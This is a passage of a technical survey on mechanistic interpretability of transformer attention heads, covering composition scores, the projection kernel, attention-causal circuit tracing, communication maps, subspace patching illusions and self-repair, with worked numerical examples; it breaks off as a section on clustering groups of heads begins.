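At a destination $q$, a head averages its values into one vector, $z = \sum_k A_{qk} W_V x_k$, and writes $W_O z$ to the residual stream. Suppose a later reader $r$ has input weights $R_r$, which could be another head's $W_V$, the input weights of an MLP neuron or the unembedding matrix. The head then contributes

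$$R_r W_O z$$

to what that reader receives. These contributions, taken over all later readers, are the reader coordinates of the head's output. Elhage and colleagues call products such as $R_r W_O$ virtual weights, because they connect two components directly however many layers lie between them. "Reader coordinates" is a way of framing several methods that researchers developed separately, and not the name of one established technique.

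These coordinates don't depend on the arbitrary choice of a head's channels, because any change of basis in $z$ cancels in $W_O z$. A description of the head can also leave out any $z'$ for which $R_r W_O z'$ is zero for every reader, because adding $z'$ to $z$ doesn't change what any reader receives.

Suppose a head has $z = (2, 1, 3)$ and $W_O$ writes these three numbers unchanged. One later component reads them with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and another with $(1, 1, 0)$, so they receive 2 and 2 + 1 = 3. Neither reads the third coordinate, although it accounts for 9/14 of the vector's squared length. A method that keeps only the direction with the most activity would keep the third coordinate and lose everything the two components receive. PCA and SAEs that reconstruct a head's output can both have this problem, because they favour directions that account for much of the output's size.

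### Why a readable direction may not matter

In a real model, there may be no unread directions. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so one layer could read every direction by itself. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the remaining layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If we add a third reader with input weights $(0, 0, 0.01)$ to the example, it receives 0.03. The third coordinate is now readable, but it probably still has little effect. Because a direction can be readable but barely used, a useful method has to measure how strongly readers read it, and preferably on which inputs.

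What a later head reads through its keys also depends on the query. We can write its attention score as

$$s_{qk} = (W_K^T W_Q x_q)^T x_k$$

For a given destination, the head reads only one direction of the source, $W_K^T W_Q x_q$, and this direction changes with $x_q$. Suppose an earlier head's output produces a key of $(4, 1)$ in a later head with two-dimensional keys. The later head reads 4 from this key if the query is $(1, 0)$, and 1 if the query is $(0, 1)$. The key weights determine which directions the head can read, and the query determines which of these it reads on a particular input.

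Because of normalisation, even a direction that no later part reads can slightly change what those parts receive. If the model scaled the vector in the original example to length 1, the two readers would receive 0.53 and 0.80. If the unread third coordinate were removed before scaling, they would receive 0.89 and 1.34. The effect is usually much smaller in a real model, where one head contributes only part of the vector that the model normalises. MLP neurons also complicate the description because their response isn't linear. If a neuron's input is far below the level at which it activates, the neuron does almost nothing whether a head adds 2 or 3.

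### Scores for pairs of heads

The simplest methods ignore particular inputs and use the weights to ask how much of one head's output another head could read. Elhage and colleagues introduced composition scores for this purpose:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the earlier head's OV circuit. $R$ is the later head's $W_{QK}^T$ for Q-composition, $W_{QK}$ for K-composition and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head cannot read anything the earlier head writes. If both matrices are rank-one, the score is the absolute cosine between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head reads.

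In a two-layer model without MLPs, composition scores showed the connection behind induction. The only significant composition was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and some of the second-layer heads. The scores were less useful in GPT-2 small, where Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that heads known to interact in the IOI circuit don't reliably have higher scores than random pairs.

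*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) attributes part of the problem to singular values. The composition score gives more weight to directions that a head amplifies strongly, so a few of them can dominate it. Suppose a head writes ten perpendicular directions, one with strength 10 and nine with strength 1. Two later heads each read ten directions equally strongly. The first reads the strong direction and nine unrelated ones, while the second reads the nine weak directions and one unrelated one. The first scores 0.30 and the second only 0.09, although the second reads nine of the ten directions the earlier head writes.

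The projection kernel ignores these strengths and compares only the subspaces. For two subspaces with $m$ dimensions each, it is

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used. If the subspaces share $k$ mutually perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular to each other, the kernel is $k$. In the example, it is 1 for the first reader and 9 for the second. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream, it would be about 5.3.

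Yamagiwa and colleagues use a kernel to compare the subspace that one head's $W_O$ writes with the subspace that another head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ reads. In a two-layer model, the kernel was large between each of two previous-token heads and the strongest induction head, while the composition score was large for only one of these pairs. In GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring pairs on the query side included S-inhibition head 8.10 with name mover 9.6, and those on the key side included previous-token heads with induction heads. The value results were much harder to interpret, and only one of the top 20 pairs connected two heads of known types.

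The two measures ranked the pairs similarly overall, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs that either measure placed in its top 3%, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that fall is a selection effect, because leaving out the pairs that score low on both measures weakens the correlation by itself.

A good measure may need to account for strength. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* criticises the projection kernel for discarding how much each head amplifies a direction. If a head writes one direction 100 times as strongly as another, treating them equally could exaggerate a connection that hardly matters. But a large singular value is also a poor guide to a direction's importance if the model's inputs rarely use that direction. Weighting directions by their activity on real text, as Bushnaq and colleagues did when they compared previous-token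 heads, addresses this but requires data.

### Narrow channels between heads

To deal with the noisy scores, Merullo and colleagues split each head with SVD and calculated the composition score for one rank-one component at a time. This revealed connections that the whole-head scores had hidden. Component 2 of S-inhibition head 8.6, counting from zero, had a composition score with name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The other S-inhibition heads showed a similar pattern. The S-inhibition heads' values also read two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 unusually strongly.

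A component like this gives the earlier head's output a single reader coordinate that affects the name mover. To test whether the model relies on it, Merullo and colleagues set the component's singular value to zero and left the rest of the head unchanged. They then measured head 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. These reductions are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 directions from one of several heads with the same role.

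The researchers then replaced a head's output with a vector along the component's output direction and varied its length. They used 200 IOI prompts, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first. For component 1 of head 8.10, changing the length moved the name mover's attention from one name to the other. Moving one way along the direction suppressed the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way suppressed the second, regardless of which was the correct answer. The component therefore carries the position signal that Wang and colleagues found in the S-inhibition heads' output. The position did not come from the particular sentence, since the vector was taken from the weights.

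An intervention on a subspace can also work by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use (see the next section). Merullo and colleagues therefore patched the inhibition components between pairs of nearly identical IOI prompts, so that the inserted values came from real inputs. This removed 97.5% of the average logit difference, compared with −8% for a baseline from earlier work. The patch changed which name the model preferred in only 35% of cases; on most prompts it weakened the original preference without reversing it. In the earlier work, a direction optimised for the task removed 111.5% of the difference and changed the preferred name in 45.1% of cases. The components do almost as well, even though the researchers chose them by their connections in the weights.

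These channels are also useful outside IOI. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that list objects and then repeat all but one, which the model has to name. Moving along one inhibition direction could make the name mover attend to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. Using the three strongest inhibition components together, the researchers found a three-dimensional space with a separate region for each list position. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which may help explain why the model does badly on long lists.

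Setting the three components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three, and to about 51% on lists of eight, which is roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four. This shows that the space controls which object the model retrieves. The intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model, because it requires knowing where the correct object is.

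Merullo and colleagues found no comparably narrow channel for K-composition between previous-token and induction heads. This may be because an induction head has to recognise many different previous tokens, and one or two directions can't distinguish them all. The projection kernel did detect this connection, so it may be better to compare whole subspaces for wide channels and single components for narrow ones. Merullo and colleagues also started from heads with known roles, and couldn't calculate query and key scores for models with rotary position embeddings.

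### Tracing what made a head attend

Weights show which signals a head could read. To find which signals cause a head to attend where it does on a particular prompt, Franco and Crovella (2025) extended the approach of *Sparse Attention Decomposition* in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. In their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), they take a case where a head attends from one token to another and look for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended there if those components had written nothing in that subspace. They also present the problem in a poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*.

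ACC first replaces the softmax with a relative score, which compares a source with the average of the others. Franco and colleagues also used this score to study Pythia. An SVD of the head's QK circuit divides the score into 64 terms, and ACC keeps the smallest set that adds up to the full score. It then divides the score among the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream and again keeps the smallest sufficient set. Repeating the procedure for earlier heads produces a circuit from one run of the model, without a second prompt or an SAE.

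The resulting subspaces had few dimensions, and removing the signals affected task performance but barely changed the residual stream's direction. ACC also found signals that control whether heads attend to the first token, and Franco and Crovella report that heads coordinate this to a surprising degree.

Choosing directions and components separately makes the result less precise. If ACC selects three directions and five components, there are 15 combinations, and many of them may have contributed nothing. Another problem is that a single strong competitor barely affects the relative score.

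*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a new method, ACC++, which treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal. For head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the 108 heads and 9 MLPs in earlier layers give almost 7,500 candidates on the query side. If component $i$ writes $o_i$ at the destination and $u_j$ is a query-side singular direction, the signal is the part of $o_i$ along $u_j$. Its length is the reader coordinate $u_j^T o_i$. The key side works the same way.

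ACC++ ranks the candidate signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, which it estimates with integrated gradients. This technique adds up how the weight responds as the input changes from a baseline to its real value. ACC++ then removes the highest-ranked signals one by one, recalculating the attention each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit. ACC++ also moves biases and rotary rotations from the QK circuit into the token vectors. This leaves a single matrix to decompose for each head, so ACC++ can analyse models that Merullo and colleagues had to leave out.

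The table gives the average number of components and signals in the circuits for single prompts, from ACC to ACC++.

| Task | Model | Components | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 |
| Gender pronouns | GPT-2 small | 114 → 27 | 263 → 28 |
| Gender pronouns | Pythia-160M | 63 → 33 | 132 → 52 |
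| Gender pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 → 8 | 806 → 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 176 → 45 | 594 → 81 |
| Later year | Pythia-160M | 78 → 43 | 177 → 88 |

The researchers describe this as 50–90% fewer components. The averages in the table correspond to reductions of 38–93%, and the smallest reductions are all in Pythia. Most of the remaining signals use only one singular direction.

A smaller circuit is an improvement only if the omitted parts don't matter. ACC++ guarantees that removing its signals from the real inputs would push the head's attention below the threshold. It stops selecting signals at that point, so it can omit others that raised the attention but weren't needed to cross the threshold. Every edge ends at an attention pattern, so the circuit also doesn't show what a head reads through its values or what an MLP reads. The researchers found that ACC++ circuits overlap substantially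 with those from ACC and from patching, and that removing selected signals often measurably affected IOI performance.

Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal based on the text where it was strongest. They counted a signal as interpretable if the description was then judged to fit such text significantly more often than random text. This was true of 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The criterion is fairly easy to meet, because a vague description can pass if it distinguishes the strongest examples from random ones. The researchers say it is meant to separate signal from noise, not to measure how good a description is.

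Circuits for individual prompts also show differences that don't appear in a list of heads. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit depended strongly on the order of the names, while in Pythia it depended more on small changes in wording. Heads received systematically different signals across these groups of prompts. When models were given the IOI task in four languages, the circuits for different languages shared many components, but the signals were often specific to one language. When the signals differ, saying that the same head takes part in the English and French circuits leaves out what it reads in each.

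### A map of every writer and reader

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* extends the composition score from selected pairs to all heads, MLP neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. If a reader were randomly rotated relative to a writer, the average of $C^2$ would be exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. This gives a chance level for comparing very different kinds of component. The paper's method scores all of the roughly 630 million possible pairs in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

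Across the seven models, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. For K-composition in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were above chance and 34% were below it. In a pair below chance, the later head reads unusually little of what the earlier one writes. For V-composition, 25% were above chance and 65% were below it. It is an open question why the two differ. In Pythia, connections above chance appeared within the first thousand training steps and those below chance appeared later, so training seems to create both patterns.

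Because so many pairs score above chance, the paper uses a stricter rule to choose edges. It compares each pair with others of the same kind whose writer and reader are the same number of layers apart. This leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads. The previous-token head 4.11 had the highest K-composition score with every induction head, although the method used no information about induction. This is good evidence that the scores can help find real connections without starting from a known circuit.

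A clustering algorithm then divided the heads into communities of strongly connected heads. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. GPT-2 small predicts a sequence of random tokens better the second time it appears. Fixing the outputs of the 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

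The paper concludes that the other 25 heads contain backup machinery for induction. The random sets don't fully test this, because a set that includes the five induction heads has a large advantage. A closer comparison would combine those five with 25 random heads from the same layers.

The map can also be used to find directions that many components share. The paper found the ten directions of the residual stream that heads and embeddings read from and write to most strongly. From these, it chose the two most closely associated with a token's position and least with its identity. Deleting the plane spanned by these two directions from the stream at every layer removed 82–96% of the improvement on repeated sequences in six models, while deleting a random plane removed at most 3%.

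The deletion was not very selective, though. It greatly increased the prediction loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 3.4 in the GPT-2 models and by more than 8 in the Pythia models. A model that can barely predict any text won't improve on a repeated sequence either, so the Pythia results don't show that the plane is specific to induction. The GPT-2 results are more informative. In GPT-2 small, deleting the top two principal components of the activations removed a similar share of the improvement but increased the loss by 7.0, compared with 1.6 for the plane from the map.

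The map shows the connections that the weights allow, which may not be the ones the model uses. For neurons, the paper provides some evidence that allowed connections are related to used ones. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 pairs had a cosine of at least 0.2 between the direction one neuron writes and the direction another reads, compared with about 14 expected by chance. On natural text, the activations of the most strongly aligned pairs, those with a cosine of at least 0.5, had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Two neurons could also be correlated because they respond to the same inputs, so an intervention would be needed to show that one affects the other.

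### Choosing directions with and without the readers

Scores for pairs use directions that come from SVD or from the components' own weights. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) instead looked for new directions in each layer's activations, based on how sensitive the next layer is to them. They first found the principal components of the activations, dropped those that hardly varied and scaled the rest to have equal variance, so a direction couldn't rank highly just because its activity was large.

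They worked backwards from the end of the network and calculated the Jacobian for each input, the matrix of gradients that shows how a small change in each direction affects each feature in the next layer. They then applied SVD to all the Jacobians together. The right singular vectors became the new directions, and those with singular values near zero could be dropped because they have almost no effect on the next layer.

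For the two readers in the earlier example, the Jacobian has rows $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$, assuming the three coordinates already have equal variance. Its singular values are 1.62, 0.62 and 0, so the method drops the third coordinate, which neither reader uses. The most important direction is about $(0.85, 0.53, 0)$, a mix of the two readers' directions. The method's directions have to be perpendicular at this stage, so they can't match both readers' directions, which aren't perpendicular.

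Gradients have an advantage over weights because they account for normalisation and nonlinear responses on inputs that actually occur. But the method still chooses one set of directions for all inputs, even though the direction a later head reads through its keys changes with the query. In a small transformer for modular addition and in an image classifier, the directions were more relevant to the computation than principal components, and in the image classifier they interacted more sparsely. In two language models, including GPT-2 small, the directions were no easier to interpret, and their interactions were sparser in some cases but still fairly dense.

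The researchers deliberately assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Superposition would violate this assumption, which could explain why the method did worse on language models, but their experiments don't establish the cause. The result shows that choosing directions by their effect on later layers doesn't guarantee interpretable units.

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) choose subspaces without considering what later parts of the model read. They start from the idea that some features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "cat", so a model can represent both in the same small subspace with little interference. Features that often occur together should instead lie in perpendicular subspaces. In a toy model with 40 features in 12 dimensions, they split the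 features into two groups of 20 and made features in the same group mutually exclusive. After training, the two groups occupied perpendicular subspaces.

Huang and Hahn find such subspaces from activations alone. They rotate the space and divide it into blocks of coordinates, then train the rotation to minimise the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block. If a block contains one group of mutually exclusive features, its activations lie along only a few lines, so neighbours are close. Mixing independent groups in a block allows many more combinations of features, which puts neighbours further apart. The method merges two blocks if they still share too much information during training.

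For the vector $(2, 1, 3)$, this approach could produce very different units from an approach based on readers. If the three coordinates varied independently, the best division would put each in its own subspace. The third coordinate would have a subspace even though no reader uses it, and the first two would be separated even though the second reader receives only their sum.

Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces on five pieces of information from known circuits in GPT-2 small, including the previous token and the position and name of the repeated subject in IOI. They patched one subspace at a time from a prompt where only the information being tested differed. They then measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and approaches 1 if a single subspace has all of it. The average over the tests was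 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE features and 0.38 or less for principal components.

The advantage was less consistent for the two IOI signals in layer 8. The SAE clusters had unadjusted values of 0.73 for the subject's position and 0.74 for its name, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for Huang and Hahn's method. But their method did better on both when each effect was divided by the number of dimensions in its subspace. A large subspace can concentrate an effect simply by containing more of the activation, so the adjusted comparison is a better test of whether a subspace isolates one variable.

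The patching tests do take later components into account, because patching a subspace changes the output only if later components use it. Huang and Hahn also propose using the weights to find which heads read from and write to each subspace, and to build circuits that don't depend on the input. Since their method doesn't use the weights to choose its subspaces, agreement with a method that does would be independent evidence for those subspaces. For the position signal in IOI, researchers could check whether the inhibition directions that Merullo and colleagues identified fall mostly within one of the subspaces for layer 8.

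## Tests a finer unit has to pass

A head's weights can be split in infinitely many ways that add up exactly to the original, so a piece from one of these splits can lack a role of its own in the model. A query-key feature, value feature or reader coordinate needs further evidence before it counts as a part the model uses. The table lists eight tests from different lines of research and the alternative explanation each one rules out.

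| Test | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|
| The pieces together reproduce the head's attention pattern and output | The pieces leave out part of what the head does |
| Changing one piece changes its predicted reader by the predicted amount | The piece has its effect by some other route |
| Random subspaces of the same size have a much smaller effect | Any change of that size would do the same |
| The head's other behaviours survive | The change damages the whole head |
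| The result holds on ordinary text | The piece matters only on the task prompts |
| Pieces can be removed in any combination | Errors in different pieces cancel out |
| The same pieces return across training seeds and methods | The pieces are an accident of one run or one method |
| The finer account predicts more than whole heads at equal length | The extra detail only makes the account longer |

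### Rebuilding a head from its pieces

The first test is necessary but easy to pass. An SVD reproduces any head exactly, even one with random weights. So does splitting the OV circuit into two arbitrary matrices that sum to the original, as long as both use the original attention pattern. For approximate pieces, the comparison should use attention weights instead of scores, because an error that shifts every score equally doesn't change the weights.

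Luger and colleagues have proposed a stricter version of this test but haven't carried it out. They suggest taking a head like the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku and finding weights for three new heads, each of which performs one of its behaviours. The three outputs should add up to the original:

$$o_q \approx o_q^{\text{years}} + o_q^{\text{words}} + o_q^{\text{lines}}$$

The sum alone proves little, because one new head could keep all the original weights while the other two write nothing. Each new head must also be limited to its own behaviour. Removing the "years" head should stop "776" from attending to "1" without affecting line widths or split words. The "years" head should also reproduce the original head's unexplained cutoff after 1986.

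Softmax makes the split harder. A head always has to attend somewhere, so each new head needs a harmless target, such as the first token, when its behaviour doesn't apply. The behaviours also compete for attention in the original head. If a token has two equally good sources, one for each of two behaviours, the original head gives each source 50% of its attention, but two separate heads could each give their own source 100% and together write twice as much. This may rarely matter in the line-width head, where the three behaviours start from different kinds of token.

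The answer-selection head would be a useful comparison because Luger and colleagues suspect that a good decomposition would leave it as a single feature with many dimensions. A method that split it as readily as the line-width head might be producing separate pieces whether or not the model has them. If a behaviour is in superposition across several heads, splitting one head would recover only part of the behaviour.

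### Predicting the effect of a change

If a value feature writes 2 units along a direction that a later neuron reads with weight 1.5, removing the feature should lower the neuron's input by 3, apart from the effect of normalisation. If a query-key feature provides 2 of the 3 points by which one source's scaled score exceeds its competitor's, removing the feature should reduce attention to that source from 95% to 73%. A much larger or smaller change would mean the account of the head is wrong or incomplete, even if the model's answer changed as expected.

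A random subspace of the same size gives a baseline for such changes. The subspaces that Lee and colleagues found with contrastive covariance moved attention far more than random ones did. But a random subspace usually contains little of a head's activity. In a head with 128 dimensions, a random five-dimensional subspace contains on average 4% of a vector's squared length. Any subspace with a lot of activity could move attention more than a random one, so a better control would contain as much activity as the subspace under test.

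A test of selectivity must measure a second behaviour. If a piece of head 10.2 in GPT-2 small only copies digits, removing it should increase the prediction error on digits but not on the head's other task, predicting the ends of web links.

Testing on ordinary text matters because it can reveal behaviours that a researcher did not think to measure. Multiple-choice questions are a small part of a model's training text, and Luger and colleagues consider it unlikely that a whole head would be dedicated to them. A piece that appears to select answers on a set of quiz questions may therefore have a broader role in other text.

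### A patch that works through a dormant path

Even if changing a direction has a selective effect, and a much larger one than changing a random direction, the model may not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a subspace can produce the expected answer through a path that is normally inactive.

A toy network with three hidden units illustrates the problem. For an input $x$, units H1 and H3 both equal $x$, and H2 is always 0. The output is

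$$0 \times \text{H1} + 2 \times \text{H2} + 1 \times \text{H3} = x$$

H1 is disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. H2 is dormant because it could affect the output but never varies. Only H3 carries information from the input to the output.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the direction halfway between H1 and H2 from a run on 5. In general, patching along a unit vector $v$ from input A into input B gives

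$$h_B + (v^T h_A - v^T h_B)\,v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on the two inputs. The projections onto $v$ differ only because H1 differs, but the patch moves both units. Here it adds 2 to each.

| Run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the shared direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
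| Input 1, with H1 and H2 both replaced | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The patched network outputs 5, as if the direction stored the input, although H3 still has its old value. Replacing H1 and H2 completely doesn't change the output, because H2 then stays at 0. A random direction would usually do worse than the chosen one, so a random control wouldn't reveal the problem.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a subspace where patching has a desired effect on the output. In the IOI task, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the circuit. They argue that such directions are likely in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. An MLP layer in GPT-2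 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on its output.

The same problem affects edits to weights. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change to a weight matrix. This could explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Successfully editing a rank-one subcomponent therefore doesn't by itself show that the subcomponent was responsible for the behavior before the edit.

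There is a second way to describe the toy network. H1 and H2 together form the vector $(x, 0)$, which equals

$$\frac{x}{2}(1, 1) + \frac{x}{2}(1, -1)$$

The first part adds $x$ to the output and the second subtracts $x$, so they normally cancel. Patching only the first part breaks the cancellation. On this description, the path contains two active parts with opposite effects and isn't dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are equivalent but find it implausible that MLP layers throughout a model would carry so many pairs of signals that cancel perfectly.

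### The reply and what remains

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They consider these directions to be facts about how networks represent information, and they point out that the toy network can be read as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two different ways.

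Wu and colleagues also criticise a test that Makelov and colleagues used to identify illusions. The test compares patching along a direction with patching along only the part of it that the next layer reads. If the second effect is much smaller, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied the test to H3, the unit that carries the input. Patching H3 from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5, but patching only the part that the next layer reads gives 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies H3 as illusory.

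Their calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector. It gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which therefore does better than H3. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the remaining vector to unit length would make H3 look even more illusory. But patching along the rescaled vector gives 5 for both H3 and the misleading direction, because a network with one output depends on only one direction. Neither version of the test can distinguish H3 from the misleading direction in this network.

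The test works better if H1 and H2 form one component and H3 bypasses it, much as the residual stream bypasses an MLP layer. The readable part of the misleading direction is then H2 alone. H2 is 0 on both inputs, so patching it has no effect, while patching H3 still works. The counterexample therefore shows that the test isn't valid in general, but it is a weaker defence of the direction in GPT-2 small's MLP layer.

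Wu and colleagues also object that this direction doesn't control the model's answer. Patching directions in MLP layers produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gave the correct name 91.6% of the time without intervention. Comparable interventions in Wu and colleagues' own work on another model succeeded about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much the logit difference fell, and it can fall without changing the model's answer. The example therefore shows that a dormant path can shift the model's preference, but not that it can control which name the model gives.

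The reply does not refute the central warning, because the toy calculation is correct under either description and the output alone can't show which path a patch used. Wu and colleagues are right that a genuine direction may include some activity that the next layer ignores. They argue that researchers should study variation that real inputs produce, but patching one direction can create a state that no input produces. A patch to H3 also creates such a state, $(1, 0, 5)$, so an unfamiliar state isn't enough to reject a result. The reason to reject the misleading direction is that its effect comes entirely from H2, which never varies on real inputs.

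Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a position direction in the residual stream. They tested its role in the mechanism as well as its effect on the final answer, and they consider patches in the residual stream less prone to this problem. Patches to a head's keys need similar checks. A key direction could combine a component that varies but has no effect on attention scores with one that affects the scores but normally stays constant. Patching along that direction could then move attention through a query-key match that the head never uses.

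### Self-repair by later heads

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are the best-known case of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training dataset. It compared each head's direct effect (its own contribution to the logits) with the change in the logits when the head's output was replaced with its output on another input. If a head contributes 2 directly but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5. For each head, the results cover only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to avoid mistaking noise for repair. Other components compensated for many heads in later layers, but imperfectly, so replacing those heads' outputs still had a small, noticeable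 effect.

Some self-repair comes from weaker suppression rather than from backup name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compared the contributions of later heads in the IOI circuit before and after ablating the name movers. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the repair. These heads normally counteract the copying of a name. When the name movers no longer promote the name, the negative heads have less to counteract and reduce its logit by less.

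Self-repair can hide a piece's effect or inflate it. Suppose a piece adds 3 to a logit, and a backup adds 2 only when that piece is removed. Removing the piece lowers the logit by only 1, which hides two thirds of its contribution. Then removing the backup lowers the logit by another 2, so the backup looks important even though it contributes nothing in the intact model.

To separate a piece's direct effect from later components' response to changing it, researchers can first measure the effect on the component that directly reads the piece's output. They can then run the changed model twice, once with later components fixed at their original outputs and once with them free to respond. The difference between the two results is the later components' response, which is part of how the model behaves after the change but not part of what the piece normally does.

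### A position signal written by five heads

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, applied several of these tests to a group of heads in GPT-2 small. They first calculated the average attention each head gives from one vocabulary item to another. These averages predict what a head will write if it ignores the order of the text and other details of the context. Five of the seven heads that departed most from the prediction were 1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7, which all write information about a token's position.

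Once differences between current tokens were removed, position explained 90–99% of the variation in these heads' outputs. Three of the five heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, whose value is the same for every destination. The position signal comes largely from how much attention that token receives. In head 1.3, a token's position predicts its attention to the first token almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). If one destination gives the first token 90% of its attention and another gives it 70%, they receive 0.9 and 0.7 times the same vector. Looking only at what the head's value weights read from the first token would miss this signal, because query-key matching creates it.

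The heads write a second representation of position, mostly in directions not used by the position embedding that GPT-2 adds to every token. At most 19% of the variance in any head's positional output was in the subspace used by the original embeddings, so the heads aren't simply strengthening them. The heads' subspaces also overlap with each other to different degrees. Heads 1.2 and 1.10 use many of the same directions, while 1.8 and 2.7 share almost none.

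Adler and colleagues found a 20-dimensional subspace that captures 88% of the variance in the group's combined output. They removed this subspace from the heads' outputs on ordinary text, leaving the position embeddings in place, and compared the result with two controls.

| What they removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The subspace, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| The same subspace, from layer 1 heads that don't write to it | 0.0003 |
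| A random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

A loss increase of 0.0117 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, means the model gives the correct next token about 1.2% less probability, as a geometric average. The effect was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028 nats, and close to zero for punctuation. The main effect is about 11 times the effect of removing a random subspace. Adler and colleagues describe it as 38 times the controls, but that is true only of the first control.

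This is good evidence that the model uses what the heads write in these directions, but weaker evidence that it uses the position signal itself. The controls remove much less activity than the main intervention, because the other layer 1 heads write little to the subspace and a random subspace contains little of the five heads' output. The intervention also seems to remove the constant part of the output in these directions, which carries no information about position but may still affect later layers. Replacing the activity with its average would remove only the variation.

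To find which later heads use the signal, the researchers measured how much each head's attention pattern changed. The changes were largest in layer 2 and shrank in deeper layers. Heads in layer 2 can't read the output of head 2.7 because it is in the same layer, so any direct effect on them must come from the four heads in layer 1. The search doesn't distinguish heads that read the signal directly from those that respond to changes elsewhere, and it can't detect MLPs or heads that read the signal only through their values. A test of reader coordinates would use each head's query and key weights to predict the change in its attention, then compare the prediction with the measured change.

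The result may not apply to many newer models. Adler and colleagues found no similar group of early heads in Gemma-2-2B, which uses rotary embeddings and so doesn't add position to the residual stream.

### Testing groups of heads found by clustering

The same problem arises on a larger scale when a behaviour is spread over several heads, because heads that are active together may not work together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) used clustering to propose groups of heads and ablation to test them.

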